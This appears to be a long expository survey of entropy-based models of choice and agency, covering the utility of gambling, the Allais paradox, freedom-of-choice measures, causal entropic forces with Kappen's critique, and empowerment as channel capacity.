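On the left side of the equation, the agent first learns whether the branch with probability x has occurred and then, if it hasn't, whether the branch with probability y has. The right side reverses the order. This is the grouping rule again. If T is continuous and has the same value for p and 1 − p, only multiples of Shannon entropy satisfy the equation.

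In *Procedural Mixture Spaces*, Rommeswinkel (2019) derives a general form of this equation by dropping the standard assumption that a lottery between a and a is simply a. The remaining axioms allow two kinds of formula. One is expected utility plus a weight times Shannon entropy. The other multiplies each utility by a power of its probability, pʳ, and replaces Shannon entropy with 1 − pʳ − (1 − p)ʳ. With r = 2, each prize in a fair toss counts for only a quarter of its utility. In *Utility of Gambling When Events Are Valued*, Ng, Luce and Marley similarly find that the entropy is Shannon's if the weights of separate events add up as probabilities do, and of another degree if they don't. In Rommeswinkel's axioms, the entropy's weight can be positive or negative, so they can describe either a taste for gambling or a dislike of it.

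### Which choices the entropy term explains

The best-known evidence against expected utility comes from Maurice Allais (1953). Many people prefer A to B and D to C among these four prospects:

- A: 100 million for certain
- B: a 10 percent chance of 500 million, an 89 percent chance of 100 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing
- C: an 11 percent chance of 100 million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10 percent chance of 500 million, otherwise nothing

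Expected utility can't produce this pattern, because moving from A to B and moving from C to D both exchange an 11 percent chance of 100 million for a 10 percent chance of 500 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Rommeswinkel points out that a penalty on entropy affects the two choices differently, because B has much more entropy than A, while C and D have about the same. The table shows the calculation with utilities of 0, 1 and 1.3 for nothing, 100 million and 500 million, and a penalty of 0.05 per bit.

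| Prospect | Expected utility | Entropy (bits) | Value with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 |
| B | 1.02 | 0.548 | 0.993 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.500 | 0.085 |
| D | 0.13 | 0.469 | 0.107 |

A positive weight would instead make B more attractive relative to A, and D slightly less attractive relative to C, so no choice of utilities could yield the Allais pattern. In this formula, the pattern is therefore evidence for an aversion to entropy.

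Diecidue and colleagues explain the Allais choices with a special preference for certainty. They also allow the taste for gambling to be negative at small and moderate levels of wealth and positive at high ones, so the same person can buy insurance and enter a lottery for a million dollars.

Michael Birnbaum and colleagues have found that the value people place on a gamble can depend on how the experimenter lists its branches. Listing a 10 percent chance of $100 as two 5 percent chances doesn't change the prospect, and cumulative prospect theory, a leading rival account, requires people to value both versions equally. If entropy is calculated over branches instead of amounts of money, the split version has 0.1 bits more. According to *Utility of gambling II*, the entropy theory accommodates the Allais choices and most of Birnbaum's data.

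In Daniel Ellsberg's paradox, most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red balls and 50 black ones than on an urn with red and black balls in unknown proportions, whichever color wins. Entropy alone can't explain this preference, because someone who thinks the two colors equally likely in the unknown urn faces 1 bit of outcome entropy with either urn. Luce and colleagues accommodate it with a formula for mixed gambles, in which some branches depend on known probabilities and others on events whose probabilities are unknown.

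### Why no utility function over outcomes can replace it

Expected utility already allows for people who like risk. If each extra dollar is worth more to a gambler than the last, the gambler prefers a fair toss between $0 and $200 to one between $99 and $101. Both tosses have 1 bit of entropy, so the gambler prefers the larger difference between prizes, not greater unpredictability.

No other utility function can reproduce a taste for entropy, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities. For any two lotteries P and Q,

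EU(½P + ½Q) = ½ EU(P) + ½ EU(Q)

If a sure apple and a sure orange have the same expected utility, so does every lottery between them. The agent with c = 0.1 is indifferent between the two fruits but strictly prefers a coin toss between them to either one, so no assignment of utilities to apples and oranges can represent its preferences as expected utility.

The agent violates the independence axiom, which requires that if P is at least as good as Q, then a mixture of P with any third lottery R is at least as good as the same mixture of Q with R. Suppose P and R are each a sure apple and Q is a sure orange. An equal mixture of P and R gives an apple for certain, while an equal mixture of Q and R is a toss between an apple and an orange. The agent values an apple and an orange equally, so independence requires it to be indifferent between the two mixtures, but it values the toss 0.1 more.

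Independence doesn't fail everywhere. If R has no outcomes in common with P, the grouping rule gives

H(λP + (1 − λ)R) = h(λ) + λH(P) + (1 − λ)H(R)

where λ is the proportion of P in the mixture and h(λ) is the entropy of a two-way gamble with probabilities λ and 1 − λ. If Q has no outcomes in common with R either, the h(λ) and H(R) terms are the same for both mixtures, so the better of P and Q remains better after mixing. The trouble arises only when branches share an outcome, because merging them removes some of the entropy. Rommeswinkel's agent satisfies independence even then, because to that agent a toss between two apples is different from an apple. The price is that its entropy term measures how much tossing goes on, not how unpredictable the fruit is.

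The entropy term can be made to fit expected utility by treating surprise as part of each outcome. If an outcome with probability p has utility u(o) + c · log₂(1/p), the average of these utilities is exactly V(a). But the utility of an apple then depends on how likely the apple was. Diecidue and colleagues show that a model that lets the value of gambling depend on the options in any way can fit every pattern of choice, even a circular one, but a specific rule such as the logarithm can be tested.

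### The dominance objection

Suppose an agent can choose between a utility of 100 for certain and a fair lottery between utilities of 100 and 99.99. The lottery never gives more than the sure option and gives less half the time. Its expected utility is 99.995 and its entropy is 1 bit, so an agent that adds c per bit prefers the lottery whenever c exceeds 0.005. Making c smaller doesn't solve the problem, because for any positive c the agent prefers a fair lottery between 100 and 100 − c to a sure 100.

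Such an agent violates stochastic dominance, the principle that replacing a possible outcome with a better one never makes an option worse. Suppose c = 1 and the agent can exchange a sure 100 for a lottery that pays 90 with probability 0.001 and 100 otherwise. The expected loss is 0.01, but the lottery has 0.0114 bits of entropy, so the agent accepts. As the probability of a loss shrinks, the expected loss falls in proportion, but the entropy falls more slowly. The agent therefore prefers a small enough chance of any finite loss, however large, to no chance of it.

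If no option has more than n possible outcomes, the agent gives up at most c · log₂ n in expected utility in a single decision, because no option has more entropy than log₂ n. This limit is only c for a coin toss, but it grows as the agent describes outcomes more finely.

An agent that dislikes entropy can make the opposite mistake. With a penalty of 0.01 per bit, it prefers a sure 99.99 to a fair lottery between 99.99 and 100, even though the lottery can't give less and may give more. The account of the Allais choices above has the same defect.

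Diecidue and colleagues study a simpler model in which people evaluate gambles by their expected utility under a function u, but evaluate sure outcomes with a separate function v. The gap between u and v is the utility of gambling. They prove that stochastic dominance holds only if u and v can be the same function, which means there is no utility of gambling.

To see why, take an outcome x and a better outcome y. A gamble that gives y with a small probability p and x otherwise dominates a sure x, so its expected utility must be at least v(x). As p shrinks toward zero, that expected utility approaches u(x), so u(x) can't be less than v(x). The same argument with a worse outcome than x proves that u(x) can't be more than v(x). Diecidue and colleagues extend the result to most rival theories of how people evaluate gambles, including prospect theory. The result doesn't strictly cover an entropy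 term, which shrinks smoothly to zero as a gamble approaches certainty and also changes how gambles rank against each other, but the lotteries above prove that an entropy term violates dominance too.

Roulette players sometimes bet the same amount on odd and even at the same time. The two bets cancel unless the ball lands on zero, which happens once in 37 spins on average, and then the player loses both. Not playing therefore dominates this pair of bets. The outcome of the pair has 0.18 bits of entropy, so a player who stakes $1 on each side would have to value a bit of entropy at more than 30 cents to prefer betting to not playing.

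Defenders can reply that the payoffs leave something out. If the player enjoys the spin, breaking even after a spin is better than never having played, so the player hasn't chosen a worse option. Diecidue and colleagues also mention practical reasons for disliking a gamble, such as the cost of drawing up a contract or a delay before the winner can use the prize. These replies seem right for people who enjoy the spin or face such costs or delays. But someone who enjoys coin tosses could take the sure 100 and toss a coin for free, and would have no reason to risk getting 99.99.

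Another reply is to give up transitivity, the requirement that preferences never run in a circle. People may follow dominance when it is obvious and their taste for gambling when it isn't. Take c = 0.01 and three options: a sure 100, the fair lottery between 100 and 99.99, and a fair lottery between 101 and 98.985. Their values are 100, 100.005 and 100.0025. The agent prefers the 99.99 lottery to the wider one and the wider one to the sure 100, but prefers the sure 100 to the 99.99 lottery because the sure 100 plainly dominates. Diecidue and colleagues find this psychologically plausible, and cite an argument by Loomes and Sugden (1982) that intransitive preferences can be rational. The usual objection is that a trader could offer such a person a series of swaps around the circle and charge a small fee for each.

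Diecidue and colleagues offer their model as a description of behavior, not as advice. A descriptive model can allow violations of dominance, because people reliably commit them in experiments when the dominance is hard to see. The replies do not help an agent that uses entropy as a proxy for knowledge or flexibility, because the lottery between 100 and 99.99 provides neither.

### Menus for uncertain tastes

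David Kreps studied a person who picks a menu now and one item from it later. Suppose a hotel guest must tell the kitchen tonight which drinks to bring up in the morning. The guest is equally likely to wake up wanting tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one is worth 0. With s for the guest's taste in the morning, a menu M is worth

V(M) = Σ p(s) · max over x in M of u(x,s)

Tea alone or coffee alone is worth 0.5, because each is the right drink half the time. A tray with both is worth 1, because the guest can always take the right one. A second, identical pot of tea adds no value.

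Standard theory assumes that people know their own tastes, so a menu is exactly as good as its best item. A menu of tea and coffee is then no better than a menu with only the preferred drink. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) uses two weaker conditions. A menu must be at least as good as any part of it, and if some items add nothing to a menu, they must also add nothing to any larger menu that contains it. Kreps proved that a person whose rankings of menus satisfy these conditions chooses as if uncertain about future tastes, as the formula describes.

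The extra 0.5 that the guest gets from having both drinks available is the value of information from the previous section, with waking up as the test.

A ranking of menus doesn't reveal the probabilities, because it depends only on each probability multiplied by its utility. A one-half chance of a taste that makes coffee worth 1 has the same effect as a one-quarter chance of a taste that makes it worth 2. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, expanded the set of choices so that the person's rankings determine an essentially unique set of possible future preferences. They also allowed for people who sometimes prefer a smaller menu, such as someone on a diet who wants cake left off it.

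### Counting options

Some economists think that having a choice is worth something in itself, apart from what the person ends up with. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) ranked menus by the freedom of choice they offer. They assumed three axioms, which are that all single-item menus offer equal freedom, that two items offer more freedom than either one alone, and that adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change their ranking. They proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three is by number of items, a principle they called "naive".

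The problem is clearest when a menu contains identical items. By the first axiom, a second pot of tea alone offers as much freedom as coffee alone. By the third axiom, the two menus remain equal when the first pot of tea is added to each, so two pots of tea offer as much freedom as tea and coffee. In Kreps's formula, the menu with two pots of tea is worth 0.5 and the menu with tea and coffee is worth 1.

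Patrick Suppes (1996) proposed measuring freedom by the entropy of the frequencies with which a person chooses the items on a menu. If the person chooses all n items equally often, the entropy is log₂ n, so it ranks menus in the same order as counting their items does. The entropy is lower if the person rarely chooses some items. A guest who wants tea nine mornings in ten has 0.47 bits of freedom with both drinks on the tray, and a guest who always wants tea has none.

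Entropy comes closer than counting to Kreps's value here, because it gives no credit for coffee that the guest never wants. But it doesn't measure how much the choice matters. Suppose the guest wants each drink equally often, and the wrong drink is worth 0.99 instead of 0. Having both drinks would then add only 0.005 to the value of tea alone, but the guest would still have 1 bit of freedom.

### When chance does the choosing

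Now suppose the hotel brings only one drink, and a waiter tosses a coin to decide which. The guest still gets tea half the time and coffee half the time, so the entropy is 1 bit, as it was with the full menu. But the menu is worth 1 and the waiter's service is worth only 0.5, because the guest always gets the drink they want from the menu and gets it only half the time from the waiter. The table compares the possibilities, treating the two identical teas as different outcomes that the guest picks equally often.

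| Breakfast | Number of options | Outcome entropy (bits) | Mutual information between choice and drink (bits) | Kreps's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two identical teas | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tea or coffee, guest chooses | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tea or coffee, coin decides | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The waiter's coin adds no mutual information. *Measuring Freedom in Games* (Rommeswinkel, 2021) uses mutual information to measure freedom when several people's choices interact. In the paper, a policy maker ranks institutions knowing how people behave in them but not their utilities. Under the paper's axioms, the policy maker adds, for each person, the average value of the person's outcomes and a multiple of the mutual information between the person's strategies and those outcomes.

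These axioms treat chance and choice differently. When chance alone determines the outcomes, the policy maker must follow expected utility, with no bonus for spread. When a person has complete control, the mutual information equals Suppes's entropy. The axiom that allows entropy to count applies only to parts of a game whose outcomes don't overlap with those of the rest. Independence for gambles still holds under the same restriction.

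Rommeswinkel's main example is the bus system of Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. Legally, no passenger had to give up a seat to another, but Black passengers who refused to give theirs to white passengers faced arrest. Some invented numbers illustrate the difference between entropy and control. Suppose passengers refuse half the time and every refusal succeeds. Sitting and standing are then equally likely, so entropy and control are both 1 bit. Now suppose half the refusals end in arrest, depending on the passenger's race. The outcomes are standing, sitting and arrest, with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, so entropy rises to 1.5 bits. Control is still 1 bit, because passengers don't choose their race. If the threat of arrest then deters all but one passenger in 100 from refusing, control can't exceed 0.08 bits.

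The duplicate teas are still a problem, because their mutual information is also one bit. Rommeswinkel lets the policy maker decide which outcomes count as different, and a policy maker who treats all tea as one outcome gets zero. The measure also depends on what people actually do. This is an advantage in the bus example, because a threat reduces freedom even when the law doesn't. It seems less fair to the guest who always wants tea and gets no credit for being able to order coffee. Empowerment is the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing, so it is one bit for that guest and still zero for the waiter's coin.

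## Causal entropic forces: moving toward the greatest variety of future paths

A position in a room or a game leads to a long series of further positions, unlike a single choice from a menu. In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) proposed scoring the present state of a physical system by the variety of whole futures that can follow it, and pushing the system toward states with higher scores. Their simulated objects balanced a pole and freed a disc from a tube, although the program specified no goal. The proposal received wide press coverage, but also drew the objection that the force should be zero in the paper's own examples.

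### From arrangements to paths

Physicists already had the idea of an entropic force. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its long molecules have far more crumpled arrangements than straight ones. Each exact arrangement is a microstate, and all the arrangements that give the band a certain length form a macrostate. The force equals the temperature times the slope of the entropy, so it points toward macrostates with more microstates.

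Wissner-Gross and Freer keep this formula but change what counts as a microstate. Theirs is an entire path through the system's possible states, lasting for a time τ. All the paths that begin in the same present state x₀ form one macrostate, so every present state has a path entropy:

S(x₀, τ) = −k Σ p(path|x₀) · ln p(path|x₀)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts nats into physical units, and the sum becomes an integral when the paths are continuous. The causal entropic force is

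F(x₀, τ) = T_c · ∇S(x₀, τ)

where ∇S is the slope of the path entropy at the present state. The formula has two free parameters. The time horizon τ determines how far ahead the paths run, and the "causal path temperature" T_c determines how hard the force pushes.

A small example shows how the horizon works. A walker stands in a corridor with positions 0 to 4 and walls at both ends. At each step, a coin toss sends it one position left or right. At a wall, it moves to the neighboring position whichever way the coin lands, because it bounces back if the toss sends it into the wall.

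| Starting position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path entropy over one step (bits) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Path entropy over four steps (bits) | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

Four tosses have 4 bits of entropy. A walker that starts in the middle has a one-half chance of being at a wall after two steps and wasting the next toss, which leaves 3.5 bits. A walker that starts at a wall also wastes its first toss, leaving 2.5 bits. With a horizon of one step, the walker is pushed only between a wall and the next position. With a horizon of four, it is pushed toward the middle from everywhere else. But in a corridor with a thousand positions, a horizon of four steps would produce a force only near the ends.

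The randomness in the simulations comes from a heat bath that gives the chosen parts of the system a new random kick at short, regular intervals. Wissner-Gross and Freer show that the force then amounts to an average of the possible first kicks, each weighted by the diversity of the long-term paths it makes reachable. The diversity is measured across the whole system, including parts the force doesn't act on directly. They also note that the force vanishes when the dynamics are the same everywhere, when the horizon shrinks to zero, or when nothing is random.

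### The four simulations

The simplest system was a particle in a two-dimensional box. With the force acting in both dimensions, the particle moved to the center. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that the center is farthest from the walls, so random motion from there has the greatest variety of paths. Under ordinary diffusion, the particle's average position would drift toward the center, but its most likely position would stay where it started.

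The next system was a pole hinged to a cart. The pole began hanging down, and the force acted only on the cart. The cart swung the pole up and then kept it upright. The explanation is that an upright pole takes less energy to swing to any other angle, so more paths are open to it. A pole whirling in circles would also pass through every angle, but always in the same direction, which would limit the variety of its angular momentum.

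The other two simulations imitated tests that researchers give to animals. In the tool puzzle, a large disc represented an animal. One small disc lay in a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter, and another lay outside. The force acted on the large disc, which knocked the outside disc into the tube, where it struck the trapped disc and released it. The large disc could then push the released disc around.

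In the cooperation puzzle, two discs were in separate compartments, each with a handle at one end of a shared string. The string ran around a movable bar that held a third disc out of reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and the drag so that moving both handles together had a much larger effect than moving one, and they placed the first two discs unevenly so that the timing mattered. A separate force acted on each of these two discs. They lined up, pushed both handles down together and brought the third disc within reach. As in the tool puzzle, the forces produced this result because an object within reach can be moved in many ways, which adds to the variety of paths.

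Interesting behavior appeared in all four systems when two conditions were met. The energy scale of the force, kT_c, had to exceed the typical energy of the system, which for the pole is the energy needed to lift it from hanging to upright. The horizon also had to be longer than the system's typical time scale, which for the pole is the time it takes to swing through a semicircle under gravity.

The discs' labels (hand, tool and food) play no part in the calculation. The force would release a disc labeled "bomb" from the tube just as it releases one labeled "food", provided that both moved in the same way. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces* objected that one could run such a simulation, see where the discs end up, and only then label them. If this means that Wissner-Gross and Freer chose their labels afterwards, the objection goes too far, because they modeled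 both puzzles on earlier animal experiments.

### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that the path entropy in these systems doesn't depend on the starting state, which would make the force zero. The argument uses the grouping rule. In a Markov process, the next state depends only on the present one and on fresh noise. The entropy of a path is then the sum of the entropies of its individual steps, each averaged over where the system might be by then:

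S(x₀) = s₀(x₀) + average of s₁(x₁) + average of s₂(x₂) + …

Here s(x) is the entropy of a single step from state x. If the system is one-dimensional and the noise is normally distributed with variance ν, then s = ½ log₂(2πeν) bits. Gravity, springs and collisions determine where a step lands on average, but they don't affect s unless they change ν. So if ν is the same in every state, every step contributes the same amount, and the total is the same for every starting point, so its slope is zero.

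Kappen's result is much broader than the first of the three exceptions that Wissner-Gross and Freer list. They say that the force vanishes if the dynamics are the same everywhere. Kappen shows that it vanishes if the noise is the same everywhere, even if the rest of the dynamics varies. The heat bath in the simulations supplies this kind of noise.

Suppose the noise does vary, because part of the floor shakes and the kicks there have four times the usual variance. Each step taken on the shaking floor then has 1 extra bit of entropy, so the formula predicts a force that pushes the particle toward it. The particle doesn't control any more of its surroundings there, since the extra bit is pure noise entropy, in the terms used for single actions.

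Making the time steps shorter doesn't avoid the problem. Halving the length of a step halves the variance of its noise, which lowers the entropy of each step by half a bit but doubles the number of steps. In the limit of continuous time, the total diverges, so the path entropy isn't defined. Kappen notes that one could instead measure how far the distribution of paths departs from the distribution under some reference dynamics. This relative entropy does depend on the starting state, and may be the source of the reported force. But Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify any reference dynamics, so in Kappen's view their account is incomplete.

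### What the walls explain

The corridor is a counterexample to the simplest reading of Kappen's result, because its path entropy is highest in the middle even though its tosses are equally random everywhere. Kappen accepts that walls could produce a force if they absorbed the particle. But the collisions in the simulations are elastic, so the particle loses no energy when it bounces, and Kappen argues that such a bounce just gives the mirror image of the path the particle would have taken without the wall.

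However, a mirror image can coincide with another path. From position 0 in the corridor, a step to the left would have ended at −1. Its mirror image ends at +1, as does a step to the right, so both tosses produce the same path and 1 bit is lost. If the steps are continuous and normally distributed, the entropy of the next position is exactly 1 bit lower for a particle that starts at the wall than for one that starts far away. The difference is 0.51 bits for a particle that starts one standard deviation from the wall, and less than 0.01 bits at three standard deviations.

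Kappen's remark is easier to defend if the path includes velocity. A particle that bounced has traveled farther than one that went straight to the same spot in the same time, so the two differ in speed. Unless they start exactly at the wall, their paths remain distinct and no entropy is lost. Wissner-Gross and Freer define their paths by position and momentum, which supports Kappen. But they also assign zero probability to any path that leaves the allowed region, which seems closer to the absorbing walls that Kappen makes an exception for than to a bounce. Suppose we remove every four-step path in the corridor that would pass through a wall and treat the remaining ones as equally likely. Six paths remain from position 0, nine from position 1 and twelve from the middle, so the path entropy is again highest in the middle, at 3.58 bits.

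Walls can therefore explain why the particle moves to the middle of the box, at least if a path records only position or if paths that cross the boundary don't count. This fits Wissner-Gross and Freer's own explanation, which is about distance from the walls. Walls at the ends of a track would also push the cart toward the middle, but they don't obviously explain why the pole rises.

Kappen mentions another possible explanation for the tool and cooperation puzzles. If the path entropy covers only some parts of the system, those parts no longer form a Markov process, and the entropy is no longer a sum over separate steps. But Wissner-Gross and Freer state that they measure diversity over all parts of the system, so this explanation doesn't seem to apply.

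### Why the pole might rise anyway

Path entropy doesn't measure how different the futures are, so it doesn't support the strong intuitive case for keeping the pole upright. Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) explains that letting the pole fall would drastically reduce the number of futures that remain. But each sequence of kicks to the cart produces one path, and away from walls, anyone who sees the whole path can work out the kicks. The path therefore has the same entropy as the kicks, which are just as random when the pole hangs down as when it stands upright.

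The entropy of the pole's final angle can differ between the top and the bottom even when the entropy of its path does not. Suppose random kicks shift the angle at every step by an amount with variance 1. Any deviation doubles by the next step near the top, where the pole is unstable, and halves near the bottom. After two kicks, the variance of the angle is 2² + 1 = 5 near the top and 0.5² + 1 = 1.25 near the bottom, so the final angle has 1 bit more entropy near the top. The path entropy is the same in both places because, once the first angle is known, the only uncertainty in the second comes from the second kick. A system that maximized the entropy of its final state, rather than of its path, might therefore raise the pole.

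The way researchers estimate path entropy may have a similar effect. Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017), in *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*, applied the force to up to 800 discs at once. They approximated the probability of each sampled path from its spread, which is the average squared distance of its points from their center. A path that covers more ground therefore counts as less probable. This makes the calculated force favor kicks that lead to wide-ranging paths, even though entropy itself does not depend on distance. If Wissner-Gross and Freer used a similar estimate, that could explain their results without answering Kappen, since their simulations would have maximized something other than the quantity in the formula.

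Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply. An independent attempt to reproduce the particle in a box "cannot reproduce the experiment reliably", according to its description on the software index Ecosyste.ms. The programmer blames an error in the code, which calculates a push in the wrong direction, so the failure is poor evidence against the original result.

### Who had the idea first

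In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, Canessa (2013) claims priority for Wissner-Gross and Freer's main equations and sets four of them beside Canessa's own formulas from 2004. The two sets are closely similar, since both obtain a force by differentiating an entropy and end with a sum or integral of forces weighted by p ln p. But Wissner-Gross and Freer's main novelty was to add up the probabilities of a system's future paths, whereas the 2004 formulas add up the probabilities of its states. Wissner-Gross and Freer themselves present the general formula for an entropic force as established physics.

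Causal entropic forces overlap more substantially with empowerment, which the computer scientist Daniel Polani and colleagues had been studying for years. In the same LessWrong thread, a member of a group that worked with Polani called the two ideas "essentially identical". They have the same motivation, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) puts empowerment and a modified causal entropic force in a single mathematical framework. But they aren't identical, because the shaking floor adds to path entropy without adding to the mutual information between an agent's actions and what follows.

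Even so, the heat bath in the 2013 simulations acts only on the parts of the system that the force can push, so its random kicks stand in for moves that an agent in the same position might have chosen. A state where the kicks lead to many different results is often one where an agent would have many results to choose from. This no longer holds when noise also affects parts of the system that the force cannot push. If a waiter flips a coin to decide a hotel guest's breakfast, the guest's future is varied in the same sense, but the guest has no control over which breakfast arrives.

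### Claims about intelligence

The 2013 article is fairly cautious. It suggests "a potentially general thermodynamic model of adaptive behavior" and mentions possible uses in fields from cosmology to economics. Wissner-Gross made stronger claims elsewhere, telling Inside Science that the work was "a grand unified theory of intelligence". In io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, Wissner-Gross suggested that intelligence may emerge from the effort to control as many possible futures as one can. This would reverse the usual story, in which a machine becomes intelligent and then tries to take over the world.

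The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked the work in the *New Yorker*, complaining among other things that the physics was made up, since real particles don't look ahead. The science writer Philip Ball first objected to this criticism, then partly accepted it. In *Stuck in the middle again*, Ball (2013) defends the work as a respectable kind of "what if" physics, which invents a law to see what would follow. But a promotional video for Entropica, the software behind the simulations, went much further. It showed the discs beside real animals and included the claim that the program could earn money by trading stocks. Ball wanted to know whether Entropica had made any money or had only done reasonably well in a simple simulated market.

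Davis told Ball that the disagreement was partly between disciplines. A physicist may admire one short equation that produces something like elementary intelligence, while researchers in psychology and AI want explanatory or computational power and "care very little about parsimony". That seems fair, but it doesn't address Kappen's question of whether the equation produces the behavior at all.

There is also a good case for the usual view that keeping options open is a result of intelligence rather than its source. An agent with almost any goal has reason to stay alive, keep its tools and avoid dead ends, because these help it reach the goal. The two accounts differ over what an agent would do when it's time to use an option. A chess player who can force checkmate will do so, although this ends the game and leaves no further positions to reach. A player who wanted only a variety of future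 positions would put it off.

In the io9 interview, Wissner-Gross says that the best Go programs choose the move that preserves the greatest fraction of possible wins. This rule differs from maximizing path entropy. Suppose one move leads to 100 equally likely continuations, of which 50 are wins, and another leads to only 10 equally likely continuations, all of them wins. The first has 6.6 bits of path entropy and the second has 3.3, but a program following this rule will choose the second. It maximizes expected utility, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0, and samples future paths only to estimate that utility.

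### Predicting groups instead of steering particles

Hornischer and colleagues later simulated groups of discs in which each disc sampled its possible future paths. The pattern the discs formed depended on how far those paths reached. The discs were scattered at random when the paths reached 0.8 disc diameters, and they formed short chains at 3.2 diameters, a labyrinth at 5.6 and a network of cells at 10.8.

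Such patterns can also form without look-ahead. In *Entropically Driven Agents*, Andrecut (2025) simulated random walkers on a grid that sense only the neighboring squares and stay still while they are touching at least two other walkers. These walkers also gather into long chains. A connected cluster spans the grid once the walkers fill about 46 percent of the squares, compared with 59 percent for walkers placed at random.

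In *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (2023), the agents maximize the path entropy of what they would see, not of the full state of their surroundings. Since an agent's view usually leaves out much of that state, Kappen's exception for partly observed systems may apply. The agents tend to move in the same direction. This alignment withstands noise of up to about 45 degrees in their predictions of the future, but only about 12 degrees in the movements they make after deciding.

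Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, use path entropy differently, to represent how little an observer knows. They assume that every available future path is equally likely and infer what a group will probably do now. In their simplest case, eight agents each choose between two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to one, and nobody knows which is which. If the four options are behind door A, an agent assigned to a future path at random goes through door A with probability 4/5. If they are behind door B, the probability is 1/5. Averaging over the two cases, all eight agents choose the same door 17 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent if each tossed a fair coin.

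With less definite assumptions about the number of options behind each door, the model predicts that the next agent chooses door A with probability (a + 1)/(a + b + 2), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of others who have chosen doors A and B. After three choices of A and one of B, this probability is two-thirds. Mann and Garnett note that this rule matches Weber's law, according to which people and animals respond to proportions more than to absolute differences.

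Staying together can protect a group. Suppose each agent has a 10 percent chance of spotting a threat behind one of two doors, and otherwise chooses at random. A lone agent avoids the threat 55 percent of the time. A group of eight that always follows any member who has spotted the threat avoids it 78 percent of the time. Mann and Garnett's model comes close to this result when a door is likely to lead to a dead end.

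Mann and Garnett propose that social rules have evolved that tend to maximize entropy. They don't assume that the agents themselves are trying to maximize it. No force acts on anything in their model, so Kappen's objection doesn't apply. The evidence for the model is limited, because theories about how individuals learn from one another's choices also predict that groups will stay together. The model also has no clear way to represent a group whose members want different things.

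## Empowerment as control over future states

Empowerment measures how much an agent's own actions can determine what it later perceives. Like causal entropic forces, it favors positions that lead to many different futures, but it leaves out the variety that comes from noise. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). They wanted a utility function that could guide any animal or robot, whatever its body or task. Chimpanzees seek social rank and people seek money, both of which let them do more things. Good players of the board game Othello try to keep many legal moves available. But *Empowerment*, a companion paper by the same three, explains that counting moves isn't enough, because several actions can have the same result and the result of a single action can vary.

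### An agent as a communication channel

In Shannon's theory, a channel connects a sender to a receiver, and noise may corrupt the signal on the way. The channel's capacity is the most information that the received signal can carry, on average, about the signal sent. Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent as both sender and receiver. It sends a signal by acting and receives one through its sensors some steps later. Its empowerment in a state *s* is the capacity of this channel:

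E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A;S′|s) = max over p(a) of [H(S′|s) − H(S′|A,s)]

Here S′ is the later state as the agent senses it, and A is an action or a sequence of actions. As in the varied-action identity, this quantity is the total variety of outcomes minus the part the agent doesn't control.

Suppose an agent has several buttons, and each spins the same 37-number roulette wheel. The result has log₂ 37 = 5.21 bits of entropy. Knowing which button the agent pressed doesn't make the number easier to predict, so the second term, the entropy given the action, is also 5.21 bits and empowerment is zero.

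Most real actions give an agent only partial control over the outcome. Suppose a light switch does the opposite of what the agent chooses 10 percent of the time. If the agent chooses "on" and "off" equally often, the light is on half the time and the outcome entropy is 1 bit. Once the action is known, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the agent's empowerment is 0.53 bits. With a failure rate of 50 percent, the outcome entropy would still be 1 bit, but empowerment would be zero.

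Empowerment also reverses the previous section's prediction about the shaking floor. Suppose the agent's pushes can have a variance of at most 3, and the noise has a variance of 1 on still ground and 4 on the shaking part. The channel capacity is ½ log₂(1 + 3/noise variance), which is 1 bit on still ground and 0.40 bits on the shaking part. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore stays off the shaking part. Similarly, in *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, an agent loses empowerment when it interacts with another agent it can't accurately predict, and this alone leads it to avoid collisions.

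### What the agent can reach and perceive

If nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about. Klyubin and colleagues start with an endless square grid on which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. In *n* moves it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so with five moves it can reach 61 cells and its empowerment is log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits. In the corner of a walled room, it can reach only 21 cells in five moves, which lowers its empowerment to 4.39 bits.

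They then put a box on the grid. An immovable box blocks some paths, so empowerment drops slightly near it, to 5.86 bits at the lowest. If the agent can push the box, empowerment near it rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can bring about about 221 combinations of its own position and the box's. But if the agent's sensors don't register the box, pushing it adds nothing and empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, because influence counts only if the agent can perceive it. The companion paper gives the example of a neuron that a person can make fire. A neurosurgeon might notice this control, but it adds nothing to the person's empowerment unless the person can perceive its effects.

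An agent's control can also depend on what it knows. Suppose someone reverses the wiring of a light switch on half of all days. An agent that doesn't know today's wiring can't choose whether the light will be on, so its empowerment is zero. Knowing the wiring raises it to 1 bit. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* calls empowerment without such knowledge "context-free" and empowerment with it "context-dependent". In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out that knowing the context never lowers empowerment on average, because the agent can ignore it.

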